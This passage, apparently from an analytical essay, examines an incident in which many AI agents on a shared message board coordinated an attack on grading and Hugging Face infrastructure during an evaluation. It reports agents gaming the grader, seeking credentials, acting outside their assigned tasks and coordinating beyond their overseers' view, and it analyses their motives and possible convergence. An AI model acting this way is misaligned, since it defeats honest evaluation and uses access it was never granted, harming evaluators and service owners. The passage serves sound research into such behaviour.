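Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chances on its own task. Coordinators had recruiters look for volunteers for these, especially agents with little budget left. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one, reasoning that "We should obey collective," but then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed KAM1196A to go ahead, first arguing that it was already poisoned and so had nothing to lose, and that the result would help hundreds of others, and finally asking it to "please honor commit."

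KAM1196A was reluctant. It wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and concluded "We'll honor." METR didn't confirm that KAM1196A then ran the experiment.

*The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay on the incident, makes the strong claim that in behaviour like this, agents had begun to treat collective expectations as reasons to accept individual losses. The exchange does sound like Gilbert's joint commitment, with one party demanding what the other owes and the other recognising the demand. But KAM1196A also calculated that its own prospects were poor and that many others would benefit, so it might have made the same decision without having promised anything. Another volunteer, which still had a very large budget, justified a similar decision by saying that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero".

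To tell whether an agent acted on its promise or on its calculation, we would need a case in which the two favoured different actions. The nearest case is that of an agent that proposed a risky experiment, which several others then tried. Minutes before finishing its task, it cancelled its own attempt because the risk seemed too high for the benefit. It seems to have acted on calculation, but METR doesn't say that it had promised anyone to go through with the experiment.

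### Who gave orders, and why agents joined the attack

The founder's successor became the most prominent coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor.

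These are large shares for one agent among 1,200, but other agents still made about 90% of the assignments. The agent wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face either. An AI classifier identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of that attack, and all eleven had stopped running by early on July 12. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, so we can't tell from the drop how much the group had depended on its leaders.

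Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Analysis agents examined the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest period and tagged every motive they found:

| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
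| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program their task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully. Taken at face value, they count against the most social interpretation of the attack, since nearly every agent wanted something that would help with its own task and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But the two motives can overlap. An agent that wanted to know how the grader worked could also expect to share the answer, and agents generally shared their discoveries freely, often with no clear benefit to themselves.

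A few agents refused to take part. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes one that called what others were doing "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". Many of those that joined had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One said it joined because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

### Did similar agents simply converge?

The agents' behaviour may need less explanation than the board's vocabulary suggests. Copies of one model, all stuck on hard tasks and reading the same messages, might do the same thing at the same time because each is responding separately to the same conditions, as people in a park all run to the shelter when it rains.

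Some of the evidence fits this. OpenAI reports that 22% of the evaluation's tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. So the agents on the board mostly had the same problem. They also had similar training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It found that some models, including the main one involved here, had occasionally improvised other channels during training, and that the training had reinforced this.

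Later attempts to recreate parts of the incident suggest that such a tendency is easy to bring out. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions included a line saying they had been trained to collaborate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line listing a shared message board in a configuration file was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. When the file listed a different service instead, none of 70 agents posted. But a trained tendency to collaborate explains only why agents look for each other. They may still model each other once they have made contact.

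Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested how much agents can achieve without knowing that other agents exist. Four agents each got a small arithmetic problem and shared a store for notes, which the instructions presented as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of them needed each other's results. In one run, the first agent worked out that C_B was 34 and the second that C_A was 39, and each had to report the product. Each saved its own number under the name in its instructions, checked the store again, found the missing number and answered 1,326.

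With the shared store, both agents in such a pair got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With private stores, no pair succeeded. An ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting also made a large difference. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs with the instruction, but in only one run without it.

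An agent in this experiment could treat its partner's number as something its own workspace had saved earlier. No agent needed to intend to communicate, and Abrahamsson and colleagues didn't measure whether any did. So the message board agents' use of each other's results is weak evidence of mutual modelling. Requests to named agents, corrections of other agents' mistakes and the countdown are much better evidence, because they make little sense unless someone else is there to read them.

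Graber makes the most precise case for convergence, in a model of when agents joined the attack. Each agent has some confidence π that the grader checks how it got its answer. Joining might solve that problem, at a rate ψ, but the agent might also get caught and score nothing, at a rate η. In the simplest version, joining pays if

πψ > (1 − π)η, or equivalently π > η/(η + ψ).

When an agent posts a discovery that makes the attack easier, ψ rises and the confidence needed to join falls. In one fitted version, η is 0.001 per hour, and ψ starts at 0.0001 per hour and doubles with each of six discoveries. The threshold starts at 0.001/0.0011, or about 0.91, and falls to about 0.56 after three discoveries and about 0.14 after all six. Roughly, an agent that is 95% confident joins immediately, one that is 60% confident joins by the third discovery, and one that is 10% confident never joins.

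In this version of the model, agents respond to the discoveries but not to each other's decisions. When their confidence varies enough, the model still reproduces five of the six features that Graber looked for, including a long period in which only a minority took part and the sudden surge that followed. It narrowly misses the sixth, the share of agents attacking late in the episode, which was 92% in reality and 83% in the model. The surge therefore doesn't show that agents joined because others had.

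The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Graber searched through thousands of combinations of settings to find it, and nobody measured how confident the real agents were. More importantly, the model can't produce the times of the discoveries and takes them from the record. It describes only the last of the three groups in Graber's account: a dozen or so coordinating agents that made the discoveries, about a hundred others that reproduced and packaged them, and roughly 700 that used the results.

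The board probably contained two kinds of collective activity. The handover and the missing owner are hard to explain without mutual modelling and common ground, so at least some small teams were probably acting jointly. Many of the agents that joined the attack may have been reacting separately to the same news, much as in the convergence explanation. For that reason, it is also doubtful that all 1,200 formed a group agent. Agents sometimes treated "the board" as an authority that could permit or forbid things, but they had no settled way of forming a collective view, and one agent's veto could count as the board's decision.

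Graber suggests a test of how far joint activity extended among the agents that joined. It compares agents that had received an assignment from a coordinator with agents that hadn't, matched by arrival hour and remaining budget. If those with assignments joined earlier or more often, being asked by a particular agent mattered to them. METR's published timeline doesn't show which agents received assignments, so the test would require more data from METR or OpenAI.
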